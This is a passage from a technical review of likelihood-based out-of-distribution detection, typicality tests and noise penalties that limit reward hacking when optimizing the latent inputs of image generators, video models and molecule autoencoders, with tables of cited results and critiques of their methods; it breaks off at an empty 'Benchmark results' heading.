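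They also construct an outlier that the norm test can't detect. Its first two entries are a random point on a circle of radius √2, and the remaining entries repeat these two in turn. The average square is exactly 1, as it should be, but entries two places apart are identical, which makes Q very large. Spectral penalties on optimized noise target the same kind of structure.

The next table gives the AUROC for single images. The two-sided test, the single-image version of the batch test, flags images whose likelihood is far above or below the usual value. The first three columns of results use deep models that predict one pixel at a time. The last column uses a linear predictor, which amounts to fitting one multivariate Gaussian to the pixels.

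| Ordinary images | Unfamiliar images | Low likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | White noise | White noise, linear predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

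The white-noise test had the best average rank, slightly ahead of a test that compares the model's likelihood with the size of the compressed image file. The fitted Gaussian also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images (AUROC 0.02), so this effect doesn't require a deep network. Since a linear predictor separates most of these pairs almost perfectly, the datasets must differ in simple pixel correlations. A high score on them is therefore little evidence that a test responds to what a picture shows.

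Wang and colleagues therefore built harder comparisons. For one, they kept only the CIFAR-100 classes with no counterpart in CIFAR-10, so the two sets differed in subject but shared a photographic style. The white-noise test's score fell to 0.58 with the deep pixel model and 0.60 with the linear one, though it reached 0.80 to 0.84 on the reconstruction errors of a variational autoencoder. On synthetic images with subtler differences in content, no test was consistently best. Wang and colleagues suggest developing such tests separately for each problem.

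### Unfamiliar images and optimized images

Nobody had optimized the images in these experiments to pass a test, so the successes are weak evidence that typicality tests can detect optimization pressure. A search can raise the reward while holding a chosen statistic at its usual value. For example, it can hold the norm fixed by rescaling each vector onto the shell. A flow's likelihood has a gradient, so a search could also hold the likelihood near the training average.

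The shifts were also far larger than those from mild optimization. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN was about 2,290 nats. If the latent vectors follow N(0, I) and the reward is linear, taking the best of 1,000 draws lowers the average log density by 4.8 nats, which is well below the standard deviation of 39 nats among ordinary draws at d = 3,072.

The tests' failures apply more readily to detecting optimization than their successes do. If a likelihood test on a face model misses CIFAR-10 images that nobody tried to disguise, it would also miss a search that ended on similar images.

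### Rival explanations

In most explanations of the puzzle, house numbers, like the centre of a Gaussian, lie where the density is high but the volume is too small to produce samples. In 3,072 dimensions, a region slightly less than half as wide in every direction has a volume smaller by a factor of e²²⁹⁰, which is enough to cancel the house numbers' entire density advantage. The explanations differ on whether the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs also has a high density there, or only the model's does.

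#### Errors in the model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute these failures to errors in the model. The typicality account treats images of house numbers as possible but very rare draws from the distribution behind CIFAR-10. They find it more plausible that this distribution would never produce one. If so, the correct density for house numbers is zero, and the model is wrong to assign them any.

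The error can be tiny. In their example, the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and a model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 other images. Each of those now has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each real image has, but the log-likelihood of real images falls by only 0.01 nats. With 100 other images, moving 0.01% gives each the same one-in-a-million probability, and the log-likelihood falls by only 0.0001 nats. Training on likelihood therefore barely penalizes such an error.

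They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. In 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the typical sequences have about 75 heads. The all-heads sequence is therefore atypical, although it is about 8.5 × 10¹¹ times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences with all heads gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, so the typical set's small size and high probability can't justify leaving all heads out.

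On this view, the batch test works because it corrects for a known fault, which is that the model gives some unfamiliar images too much likelihood. Flagging unusually high values will catch those images whatever the true distribution looks like. This seems right, so we can't use the test's success to decide between the two accounts.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence for model error. They trained a PixelCNN++ model to give particular unfamiliar images a low likelihood while keeping the likelihood of ordinary images high. Models without the fault therefore exist, but standard training doesn't find them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that the two kinds of images never overlap can't be tested. Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical of it in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020), because even slight Gaussian noise on the pixels makes every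 image possible.

Wang and colleagues constructed a case where the typicality account holds. They used a trained variational autoencoder as the true distribution and made outliers by setting half of each latent vector to zero, which moves the vector towards the origin and should raise the true density. A PixelCNN++ model trained on 80,000 ordinary samples correctly gave these outliers a higher likelihood. It is still an open question whether images of house numbers are outliers of this kind.

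#### Low intrinsic dimension

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain why the volume is so small in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. Simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so they lie near a surface of lower dimension. A model can assign very high density along that surface but almost no total probability.

A mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions illustrates this. The main component is a flat sheet with standard deviations of 1, 1 and ε. The other component, with weight δ, is a thin thread with standard deviations of ε, 1 and ε. The thread has the higher peak density whenever ε is less than about δ. If δ is one in a million and ε is one in ten million, the thread's peak density is ten times the sheet's, but only one draw in a million comes from the thread.

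Their detector estimates the local intrinsic dimension at an image. For a flow, this is roughly the number of latent directions in which a small step visibly changes the image. The detector flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its dimension is low. On house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.063 to 0.936 for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and from 0.064 to 0.944 for a diffusion model. On celebrity faces, the flow's AUROC reached only 0.655. These figures are somewhat generous because they use the best pair of thresholds at each false alarm rate, which a tester couldn't choose without examples of the unfamiliar images.

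Kamkari and colleagues reject poor model fit as the cause, because some models also gave their own samples a lower likelihood than unfamiliar images. But they accept that the model differs from the true distribution in a region of tiny volume. This is close to what Zhang and colleagues claim, so the two accounts seem largely compatible.

#### Entropy

A third account starts from an identity. Let P be the distribution of ordinary images, Q that of unfamiliar ones and p the model. Then

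(average log p under Q) − (average log p under P) = H(P) − H(Q) − KL(Q‖p) + KL(P‖p),

where H is entropy. If the model fits well, the last term is small, and unfamiliar images get the higher likelihood whenever their entropy is lower by more than KL(Q‖p). In the Gaussian example above, the entropy is lower by 685 nats and KL(Q‖p) is 133 nats, which leaves the gain of 553. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) adds that when the entropy gap is large and the likelihoods don't vary much, detection fails for almost every pair of images, and not only on average.

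Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the effect of entropy directly by adding Gaussian noise to images of house numbers to raise their entropy. As the noise increased, the AUROC of a plain likelihood test rose from near zero to almost 1. This is good evidence that entropy drives the ranking, although it doesn't show whether the model's density is correct.

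### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

The problem is still open. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, lists it as a known weakness of density-based detectors. It seems to depend on the kind of data, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) describes it as rare in tabular data.

Kim and Yoon's method adds more noise to an image the less it resembles the training images, as measured by a separate network pretrained on a large image collection. The flow's likelihood then ranks ordinary images above unfamiliar ones on all ten pairs of datasets they tried. However, the method works about as well when the flow receives only the noise, without the image. The information about content therefore comes entirely from the pretrained network, and the flow only measures how much noise was added.

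Other work tries to use more information from inside the generative model. *SCOPED* (2025) applies typicality to single inputs of diffusion models, with a threshold set on ordinary data. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for reducing each input to one or a few numbers. Its own test works on batches and keeps the likelihood at every node of a probabilistic circuit, a layered model that combines simple distributions. Keeping more numbers should make it harder for an unfamiliar batch to look ordinary by accident, but a search with access to the test could still optimize against all of them.

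Detectors built on classifiers avoid likelihoods, but *Position*, a critique of these detectors, points out that a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them.

### Dependence on coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh raise an objection that applies even to a perfect model. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when a change of coordinates stretches some regions and compresses others. In one dimension, if x has density p(x) and y = f(x) for an increasing function f, then y has density p(x)/f′(x).

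Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The table gives the density at three points when the same quantity is recorded as x, x² or x⁴.

| Coordinate | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.5 | Density at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 2 | 0.62 |

Only the labels change between rows, and x is below 0.1 in 1% of draws in every row. But a test that flags low densities would flag points near 0 in the first row and points near 1 in the last. In the middle row the density is the same everywhere, so that test can't rank the points. A typicality test also fails there, because every point's log density equals the average and so every point passes.

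Le Lan and Dinh prove that the same can happen in any number of dimensions. Under weak conditions, an invertible map turns a distribution into a uniform one on a cube, and stretching a single coordinate can give every point almost any chosen density.

Even when the distribution is fixed in advance, a point's density depends on the choice of coordinates. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a continuous, invertible map that leaves N(0, I) unchanged but exchanges the densities of two chosen points. Two decoders can therefore generate the same distribution of images from N(0, I), while one produces a given image from a vector on the shell and the other from a vector near the origin, so a norm test can't establish that an image is unusual in itself. These maps are artificial, and Le Lan and Dinh know of few cases where anyone has distorted inputs to mislead such a test, but image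 formats, camera settings and downsampling also change the coordinates.

The objection is weaker when the question is whether someone optimized a latent vector. The sampler draws from N(0, I) in known coordinates, and the tester wants to know whether the vector came from that sampler. Optimization pressure and KL divergence also don't depend on the coordinates. KL divergence uses the ratio of two densities, and a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor.

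Le Lan and Dinh also recommend ratios for anomaly detection, comparing the density of ordinary data with that of a background distribution of anomalies. The tester then has to guess what the anomalies look like. For a linear reward in a known direction, the shifted Gaussian serves as the anomaly distribution, and the ratio gives the directional test described earlier.

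## Experiments that optimize the input noise of image and video generators

Diffusion models provide the most direct test of shell constraints. Their input noise follows N(0, I) in known coordinates by design, so the geometry applies to it exactly. Experiments have to establish whether keeping the noise plausible also keeps the output good when a search optimizes the noise to raise the output's score.

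### Gradient ascent through the decoder

Tang and colleagues call their method Direct Noise Optimization (DNO). For each picture, the program repeats four steps:

1. Run the 50 denoising steps on the current noise z to get the picture M(z).
2. Compute the reward r(M(z)).
3. Differentiate backwards through all 50 steps, which shows how the reward responds to each number in z.
4. Move z a short distance in the direction that raises the reward.

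The generator's weights never change, so the search starts afresh for every picture. It takes several minutes on one graphics processor.

The search adjusts both the starting noise and the noise added at every denoising step. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this means optimizing about 836,000 numbers instead of the 16,384 in the starting noise alone. The extra dimensions can only raise the highest reachable reward, and Tang and colleagues found that they also made the search faster. But they allow more reward hacking, because the highest value of a linear reward on the shell grows in proportion to √d.

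They prove that the average reward rises with every step if the steps are small enough. Suppose the gradient of r(M(z)) changes by at most K per unit of distance, and each step multiplies the gradient by η. The average reward then rises by at least

(η − Kη²/2) · (average squared length of the gradient),

which is positive for any η below 2/K until the gradient vanishes. This guarantee covers only the proxy reward, so the true value can fall at every step.

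The gradient can vanish because the reward is at a peak or because the decoder no longer responds to changes in the noise. It can also vanish because the reward increases only in directions where the decoder can't move its output. For example, if a decoder produces only points on a horizontal line and the reward is height, no change in the noise can increase the reward. A perfect decoder for the flat ring described earlier would likewise have stopped the search at the ring's outer edge, but the trained decoder did not.

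### A penalty on implausible noise

To keep the noise plausible, Tang and colleagues cut z into m pieces of k numbers each, by default pairs. For Gaussian noise, the average of the pieces is close to zero and their covariance is close to the identity matrix. Let M₁ be the length of the average piece, and let M₂ be the largest error in the pieces' mean square along any direction. Standard concentration inequalities bound the chance of deviations this large by

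p₁ = 2·exp(−m·M₁²/(2k)) and

p₂ = 2·exp(−½m·(√(1+M₂) − 1 − √(k/m))²).

Both bounds are capped at 1, and p₂ is 1 if the expression in the outer brackets is negative. The program computes both bounds for 100 random shuffles of z and takes the smallest value as the indicator P(z). During the search, the program adds the average of log p₁ + log p₂ over random shuffles to the reward, multiplied by γ, which sets the strength of the penalty.

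The two bounds differ greatly in sensitivity. At d = 65,536, raising every entry by 0.02 moves the vector by 5.1 and lowers p₁ to roughly 0.003. A norm test would not detect this shift, because the squared norm rises by only 26, compared with a standard deviation of 362. But p₂ is only weakly sensitive to the norm, and falls to 1% only when the vector is about 6 units too long, which is more than eight standard deviations of the norm.

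Because P(z) is computed after shuffling the entries of z, it can't detect when a search has reordered the entries of an ordinary draw to raise the reward. The shuffling also makes one of Tang and colleagues' examples puzzling. They filled z with four copies of a shorter noise vector, got a poor picture, and report that P(z) identified the noise as improbable. But a random shuffle pairs an entry with one of its own copies only about 1.5 times in the whole vector, so the covariance of the pairs should look almost normal.

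### Black animals and bright pictures

In the main test, the reward conflicts with the prompt. Tang and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a black animal while optimizing for brightness, or for a white animal while optimizing for darkness. The animal's colour then shows whether the search has overridden the prompt. They ran each search from 1,000 random seeds, with and without the penalty, and used two other models to score how well each picture matched its prompt.

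The penalty slowed the search slightly, but the pictures matched their prompts much better throughout. At almost the same brightness or darkness, the search without the penalty was more likely to produce animals of the wrong colour. Some pictures from the penalized search kept the animal's colour and made the background pure white or black instead, which the base model can't do through prompting alone.

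P(z) fell along with both prompt-match scores. After about 20 steps of the "black duck" search, P(z) was near zero and the duck looked blue. These quantities all change as a search proceeds, so they would be correlated even if implausible noise did no harm. The comparison at equal reward is better evidence that the penalty helps.

Brightness may be an unusually easy case. If brightening a picture shifts many entries of the noise in the same direction, testing their mean is close to testing along the reward direction, where the detection limit doesn't grow with dimension. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty worked less well with k = 1, where it checks only the mean and mean square of the entries, than with k = 2 or k = 10.

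### Learned preference rewards

Tang and colleagues also optimized the Aesthetic Score, HPS-v2 and PickScore, which other researchers had trained on human ratings or choices. Each score in the table is the one the search optimized.

| Method | Time per picture | Aesthetic Score | HPS-v2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 2 seconds | 5.37 | 0.278 | 21.1 |
| Best of about 300 pictures | 10 minutes | 6.53 | 0.298 | 22.1 |
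| DNO with penalty | 3 minutes | 7.20 | 0.303 | 23.2 |
| DNO with penalty | 5 minutes | 8.59 | 0.324 | 25.1 |

The penalty mattered less here. Without it, P(z) fell much more slowly than under the brightness reward, and Tang and colleagues used only a tenth of the earlier penalty strength. When the Aesthetic Score was the target, the penalty barely affected the speed of the search but kept the other two scores from falling. They suggest that the Aesthetic Score already penalizes unnatural pictures, which would keep the search closer to ordinary pictures.

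Another reason is that the geometry would in principle let a search reach these scores while its noise still had an ordinary norm. If the scores of random pictures are roughly normal, the best of 300 should be about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, so one standard deviation of the Aesthetic Score is about 0.4 points. By that estimate, the five-minute search gained about 8 standard deviations, or 35 nats of optimization pressure. This is below the two-standard-deviation limit of a norm test, which under a linear reward is 181 nats for the starting noise alone and about 1,290 for all the noise.

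A non-differentiable reward can still be optimized through the noise. Tang and colleagues slightly perturb the noise, record how the image and its score change, and estimate the reward's gradient from the differences. With four perturbations per step, this method substantially reduced the size of the compressed image file and raised the Aesthetic Score, which they treated as a black box for this test.

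### Matching moments and the power spectrum

ReNO, a 2024 method for one-step image generators, penalizes input noise with an unusual norm. Hwang and colleagues show that when the noise has many dimensions, this penalty constrains only its second moment, the average of its squared entries.

Their own loss has two parts. For the nth moment, the first part is

| |average of zᵢⁿ|^(1/n) − μₙ^(1/n) |,

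where μₙ is the nth moment of a standard normal variable. They use only n = 1 and n = 2, which fix the mean and the norm. The second part takes the Fourier transform of the shuffled noise, divides the magnitudes by √d, and averages them in random groups of 16. It then penalizes each group's distance from 0.875, which is close to the exact expected value of 0.886.

The grouping preserves the natural variation among magnitudes, which have a standard deviation of 0.46 in real noise. A penalty that made each magnitude as likely as possible would drive them all to the same value, 1/√2. The Fourier transform also makes the loss fast to compute. In one test, computing the loss took about a fiftieth as long as computing Tang and colleagues' penalty.

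#### When only one part matches

Hwang and colleagues tested both parts on FLUX, a one-step image generator with 65,536 noise values. Pictures were visibly worse when either the distribution of the noise values or their spectrum was wrong, even if the other was right.

They also started from a checkerboard pattern and minimized each penalty for up to 10,000 iterations, with no reward. The norm penalty, the kurtosis penalty, and a third penalty on the mean and variance all left a strong checkerboard. These penalties ignore the order of the entries, so entries with equal values receive equal updates and an exact checkerboard can never break up. Tang and colleagues' penalty removed more of the pattern but left visible structure. The new loss produced random-looking noise and a clean picture.

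This success is surprising at first, because shuffling destroys the checkerboard before the loss measures the spectrum. The loss may work partly by adding randomness to the vector. It uses absolute differences, so its gradient doesn't shrink as the difference shrinks, and each new shuffle pushes the entries in a different direction.

#### Held-out scores at equal reward

In the reward experiments, Hwang and colleagues optimized the Aesthetic Score on animal prompts for 500 iterations. They also recorded ImageReward and HPSv2, two learned scores that the search didn't optimize. A penalty can look good just because it slows the search, so the fairest comparison is at equal proxy reward. The table shows each method at the checkpoint where its Aesthetic Score was closest to 8.1.

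| Penalty | Iterations | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0 | 5.99 | 0.830 | 0.296 |
| None | 500 | 8.11 | 0.346 | 0.264 |
| Mean and variance | 500 | 8.14 | 0.423 | 0.274 |
| Mean and covariance (Tang and colleagues) | 500 | 8.08 | 0.638 | 0.283 |
| Norm (ReNO) | 500 | 8.15 | 0.775 | 0.288 |
| Kurtosis | 500 | 8.05 | 0.804 | 0.292 |
| Moments and spectrum | 400 | 8.11 | 0.824 | 0.293 |

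Without a penalty, ImageReward fell by more than half. The moment-and-spectrum loss kept both held-out scores almost at their starting levels. The penalties therefore prevented damage, but no method raised either held-out score above its starting level, despite the two-point gain in the Aesthetic Score.

Penalties that describe a Gaussian more fully don't always rank higher. The kurtosis penalty does nearly as well as the full loss although it constrains only the tails of the distribution of values. The penalty on mean and variance does much worse than the norm penalty, even though the mean and variance together determine the norm. The strength of each penalty's gradient, or chance, may matter as much as the statistic the penalty matches. Hwang and colleagues state that their method beats both ReNO and the penalty from Tang and colleagues at every checkpoint, but its ImageReward is slightly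 lower than both at 200 iterations and slightly lower than ReNO's at 300.

Optimizing PickScore, which measures both a picture's quality and how well it matches its prompt, gave a different result. Without any penalty, it raised ImageReward from 0.483 to 0.520 and HPSv2 from 0.275 to 0.288. At a PickScore of about 0.248, ImageReward reached 0.582 with the moment-and-spectrum loss, 0.550 with Tang and colleagues' penalty, and 0.534 with ReNO. The choice of proxy thus affected the held-out scores at least as much as the choice of noise penalty. As with gold reward models, the held-out scorers don't detect errors they share with the proxy.

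Disagreement between scorers can also help decide where to apply a constraint. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) train image generators by reinforcement learning instead of optimizing noise. They compare each image's rank under the proxy with its average rank under two other reward models, and apply a KL penalty only when the proxy ranks it much higher. They report that penalizing about 10% of the samples is enough to prevent reward hacking. The method depends on the other reward models making different mistakes from the proxy.

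### Steering video models towards failures

In StressDream, Seo and colleagues combine a penalty on (‖z‖ − √d)² with the shuffled-block and spectral penalties described earlier. They ask a vision-language model whether a specified event, such as coffee beans spilling, happens in the generated video. The reward is the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

Differentiating through dozens of denoising steps of a video model is computationally demanding, so they take the gradient of the reward with respect to the finished video, multiply it by a constant, and use the result as the gradient with respect to the noise. The search therefore only approximates gradient ascent on the reward.

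Seo and colleagues' most informative experiment uses a simulated car with known rules. At each step there is a 20% chance that the car turns the wrong way, and it fails if it enters a circle of radius 0.25 metres. For 5,000 sequences of steering commands, they computed whether a failure was possible. They then searched for failures with a video model of the car that uses 1,024 noise values. With the penalties, the search found most of the possible failures and seldom produced impossible ones, but without the penalties it produced many impossible ones. Random sampling rarely produced impossible failures but missed many possible ones, even with ten samples per sequence.

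The true value is known exactly in this experiment, which is rare in this literature, and constraining the noise clearly helped. But the experiment removed all three penalties together, so it doesn't separate the effect of the norm penalty from the effects of the other two.

Results on large models support the same conclusion. In a driving model with 921,600 noise values, removing the penalties lowered both the quality of the videos and how well they showed the requested event, according to a separate evaluator. For robot manipulation, steering raised the share of failures that the model predicted from 54% to 94%. All 100 test recordings were real failures, so the evaluation could not measure false alarms.

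A test on physical robots provides some of the missing evidence. Seo and colleagues gave less weight to training demonstrations that failed in the steered videos, and the robot's success rate rose from 39% to 71%. Reweighting would probably not have helped so much if most of the failures in those videos had been unrealistic.

Keeping the noise plausible only restricts the search to videos the model can produce. A driving model never trained on collisions couldn't show one even when steered. Seo and colleagues also warn that the score may rise without any meaningful change in the video, a kind of hacking that leaves the output looking ordinary.

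### Penalizing drift in the pictures

*MIRA* argues that constraining the noise is not enough and that the constraint should apply to the pictures. In its tests, DNO still hacked rewards with the noise penalty switched on. For a prompt requesting a fly, DNO produced a picture that had a high Aesthetic Score but didn't contain a fly. When DNO optimized a picture of a white cat for darkness, the result was almost completely black.

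The proposed alternative minimizes

−r(x) + β·KL( pictures from z ‖ pictures from z₀ ),

where z₀ is the starting noise and β sets the strength of the penalty. Pictures from the same z can differ because the sampler adds fresh noise at later steps. The comparison is with the pictures from one starting vector, not with everything the generator might produce for the prompt. A completely different but equally ordinary picture would therefore incur a penalty, which makes this constraint more like a limit on distance from the start than a shell constraint.

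#### What the proposition establishes

The proof of *MIRA*'s proposition about closeness in noise space replaces the denoising process with a one-dimensional one that multiplies the current value by θ at each step and adds noise with variance σ². When θ is above 1 and there are many steps, the KL divergence between outputs from two starting points z₁ and z₂ is close to

(θ² − 1)·(z₁ − z₂)² / (2σ²).

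With σ = 1 and a distance of 0.1, this is 0.015 nats for θ = 2 and 50 nats for θ = 100, so no single distance limit works for every decoder. But for any given decoder in this example, the divergence shrinks to zero as the two starting points approach each other.

The proposition does not establish what a rule requiring the noise to look Gaussian can achieve. DNO's penalty is such a rule, and z can move far and still satisfy it, so the case against the penalty depends mainly on the experiments.

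#### What the penalty measures

The KL divergence in the objective is intractable, so the program uses a penalty based on the score s, the gradient of the log density at a denoising step. The program sums σₜ²·‖s‖² over all steps, where σₜ² is the variance of the noise added at step t, first for the starting noise and then for the current noise. The penalty is β times the first sum minus the second.

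This difference is zero at the start but becomes negative whenever the second sum is larger, so it is neither a distance nor a KL divergence, since those are never negative. *MIRA*'s derivation also sets s equal, up to sign, to the added noise divided by σₜ². The added noise has length σₜ·‖ε‖ for a standard Gaussian vector ε, so σₜ²·‖s‖² equals ‖ε‖². On this reading, the penalty stops the search from shrinking its noise vectors, so it is a one-sided constraint on their norm. If the program instead takes the score from the network's prediction, the penalty measures the length of the predicted noise.

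In the experiments, the search also optimizes the noise added at every step. The noise then fully determines the final picture, so the KL divergence between two different pictures is infinite. The penalty may still work well in practice, but the derivation gives little reason to think it measures drift in the pictures.

#### Win rates and unequal rewards

*MIRA* compares methods mainly by win rate, the share of prompts for which a judge, usually GPT-4o, prefers one method's picture. The table gives average rewards on 45 animal prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the win rate of the new penalty over DNO.

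| Reward | No optimization | Best of 50 | New penalty | DNO | New penalty's gain as a share of DNO's | Win rate over DNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 5.37 | 6.11 | 5.65 | 9.04 | 8% | 80% |
| Brightness | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 87% | 78% |
| Darkness | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 1.04 | 84% | 64% |

The gains in Aesthetic Score from taking the best of 30, 40 and 50 pictures all imply a standard deviation of about 0.33 points. DNO therefore gained about 11 standard deviations and the new method gained 0.84, the gain expected from taking the best of three random pictures. Generating three pictures takes about seven seconds, while each optimized picture took five minutes. The 80% win rate compares very heavy optimization with almost none, so it doesn't establish which constraint is better. A fairer comparison would stop DNO once it reached a score of 5.65, which *MIRA* doesn't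 do.

The drift measurements have the same limitation. On a standard measure of distance between sets of images, the new method's images were 0.063 from the base model's, and DNO's were 0.281. We would expect less drift from a search that raised the score so little.

The brightness and darkness experiments provide much better evidence for the new method. It achieved more than 80% of DNO's gain, and the judge, GPT-4o, still preferred its pictures in most cases. But GPT-4o's instructions also favoured soft, natural lighting and pictures that were not overly saturated or entirely black or white, so it would tend to prefer the less optimized picture even if both matched the prompt.

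People judged the images similarly without those instructions. In a study, 100 anonymous volunteers preferred the new method to DNO in 80.3% of comparisons on pictures optimized for the Aesthetic Score, though the gap in proxy reward was presumably just as large. On SDXL, a larger generator, with HPSv2 as the reward, the new method won only 55.8% of comparisons with DNO. On a faster version of SDXL, it won 63.4% against ReNO.

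With equal computing time and the Aesthetic Score as the reward, the new method beat the best of 50 random pictures on 53% of the 45 prompts, which is indistinguishable from chance. It won about 80% of the time when the reward was brightness or darkness, on which random pictures seldom score highly.

DNO's reward rises steadily with the number of denoising steps, which *MIRA* treats as another sign of hacking. But every extra step gives the search another 16,384 numbers to adjust, so the reward should rise even if the proxy were perfect. *MIRA*'s main experiments used 100 steps and so adjusted about 1.65 million numbers, 25 times as many as Hwang and colleagues' experiments with FLUX. This may partly explain why constraints on the noise failed so visibly in *MIRA*'s experiments but kept held-out scores nearly unchanged in Hwang and colleagues' experiments.

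## Experiments that search a latent space for molecules

Chemists also search latent spaces, usually for a molecule with a desired property. A failed search is easier to recognize with molecules than with pictures, because a program can check whether the decoder's output describes a molecule. But a trained encoder determines where the known molecules lie, and they may not be on the Gaussian shell.

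### The search loop

Most of these experiments use latent-space Bayesian optimization, which suits properties that are expensive to measure. Boyar and Takeuchi (2023), in *Latent Space Bayesian Optimization with Latent Data Augmentation for Enhanced Exploration*, describe the usual loop. It starts with a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on many molecules without measurements. A program then repeats four steps:

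1. Encode the molecules whose property is known.
2. Fit a surrogate model that predicts the property from the latent vector. This is usually a Gaussian process, which also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Find the latent vector with the highest acquisition function. A common choice is expected improvement, the average of max(f(z) − f*, 0) over the surrogate's uncertainty about the property f(z), where f* is the best value measured so far.
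4. Decode this vector, measure the new molecule's property, and add the result to the data.

The third step optimizes a proxy, expected improvement, which rises with the surrogate's uncertainty. The surrogate is most uncertain far from the data, where the decoder is also least reliable.

Many decoders write molecules as text in SMILES notation. Ronen, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating over-exploration in latent space optimization using LES*, give the example of "C1CCCCC1", which describes a ring of six carbon atoms. The two 1s mark where the ring closes. "C1CCCCC2" is invalid because neither digit is paired. In a newer notation, SELFIES, every string describes a molecule, but the molecule may still be unstable or impractical to make.

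Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal (2021), in *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty*, show such hacking with a decoder that produces only valid molecules. They optimized penalized logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in an oily liquid rather than water, with penalties subtracted for large rings and difficult synthesis. Gradient ascent reached a score of 23.7, but only 1% of the top ten molecules passed standard quality filters. The best molecule that passed scored 1.2.

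A mismatch between encoder and decoder can also mislead the surrogate. Boyar and Takeuchi found that decoding a latent vector and re-encoding the result often gives a different vector, especially in low-density regions. The property measured for the original vector then belongs to a molecule that the encoder maps to a different point.

*Good practices for Bayesian Optimization of high dimensional structured spaces* (Siivola, González and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways to limit the search region: a box, an ellipsoid, a convex hull and a cap on how far decoding and re-encoding moves a point. The choice made almost no difference, because the decoder turned points outside the data into objects that encoded back towards it. These latent spaces had only three to six dimensions, too few for points to concentrate in a thin shell, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

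### Why a box misses the shell

Most methods search a box, limiting each latent coordinate to between −δ and δ. Moss, Ober and Diethe (2025), in *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS*, object that no such box can target only the shell. At d = 128, Gaussian draws have norms near 11.3. A box needs a δ of about 4 to contain 99% of them, but random points in that box have norms around 26. With δ = 1.73, random points in the box have norms near 11.3, but only about one Gaussian draw in 70,000 falls inside.

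Moss and colleagues also report that 95% of 5,000 training molecules encoded by their 128-dimensional VAE lay within a shell of thickness 0.06. This doesn't show that the codes follow the prior, N(0, I), because a shell containing 95% of draws from the prior would be about 2.8 thick. They give neither the shell's radius nor a definition of thickness. If the codes are roughly Gaussian with typical norm R, their norm has a standard deviation of about R/√(2D), where D is the effective dimension and is at most 128. An absolute thickness of 0.06 then requires R to be no more than about 0.24, which puts the codes close to the origin. If 0.06 is instead a fraction of the radius, the codes can't be Gaussian, because D would have to exceed 2,000.

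Part of the explanation may be that they measured encoder means, whereas the decoder trains on each mean plus noise. Even if the noisy vectors match N(0, I) overall, the means have variance below 1 in each direction, because the noise accounts for the rest on average. The means then lie inside the shell that the decoder's training inputs occupy.

*Match the Geometry Before the Surrogate* (Průšek, Novozámský and Šroubek, 2026) reports fuller measurements for a 256-dimensional SELFIES model. The encoder means of 249,455 molecules had an average norm of 7.98, about half the prior's typical norm of 16, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The formula above predicts a standard deviation of 0.70 from the means' effective dimension of 64.7. These codes form a shell, roughly the one expected if about 65 directions had variance 1 and the other 190 or so had variance near 0.

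### Sampling instead of maximizing

COWBOYS, the method that Moss and colleagues propose, has no search region. It samples latent vectors from the prior, conditioned on predicted improvement:

new density of z ∝ p(z) · P( f(h(z)) > f* ),

where h(z) is the most likely molecule for z. The surrogate works on chemical fingerprints, lists of a molecule's structural features, instead of latent vectors.

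Under this rule, no latent vector becomes more than 1/Z times as likely as it was under the prior, where Z is the predicted probability of improvement averaged over draws from the prior. This cap loosens as f* rises and improvements become rarer. It applies only to exact samples, but COWBOYS runs short chains from the best code so far and, when it has more samples than it needs, keeps those with the highest expected improvement.

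Each step of a chain proposes

z′ = √(1−β²)·z + β·ξ, with ξ drawn from N(0, I) and β initially 0.1.

The expected squared norm of the proposal is (1−β²)·‖z‖² + β²·d, so proposals move towards the shell on average, whether z lies inside or outside it. The proposal already accounts for the prior, so the standard algorithm accepts or rejects it using only the predicted probability of improvement. The published pseudocode also multiplies by the prior density, which counts the prior twice. If the program does the same, the chains tend towards norms near √(d/2) instead of √d, which at d = 128 means 8 instead of 11.3.

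#### Benchmark results

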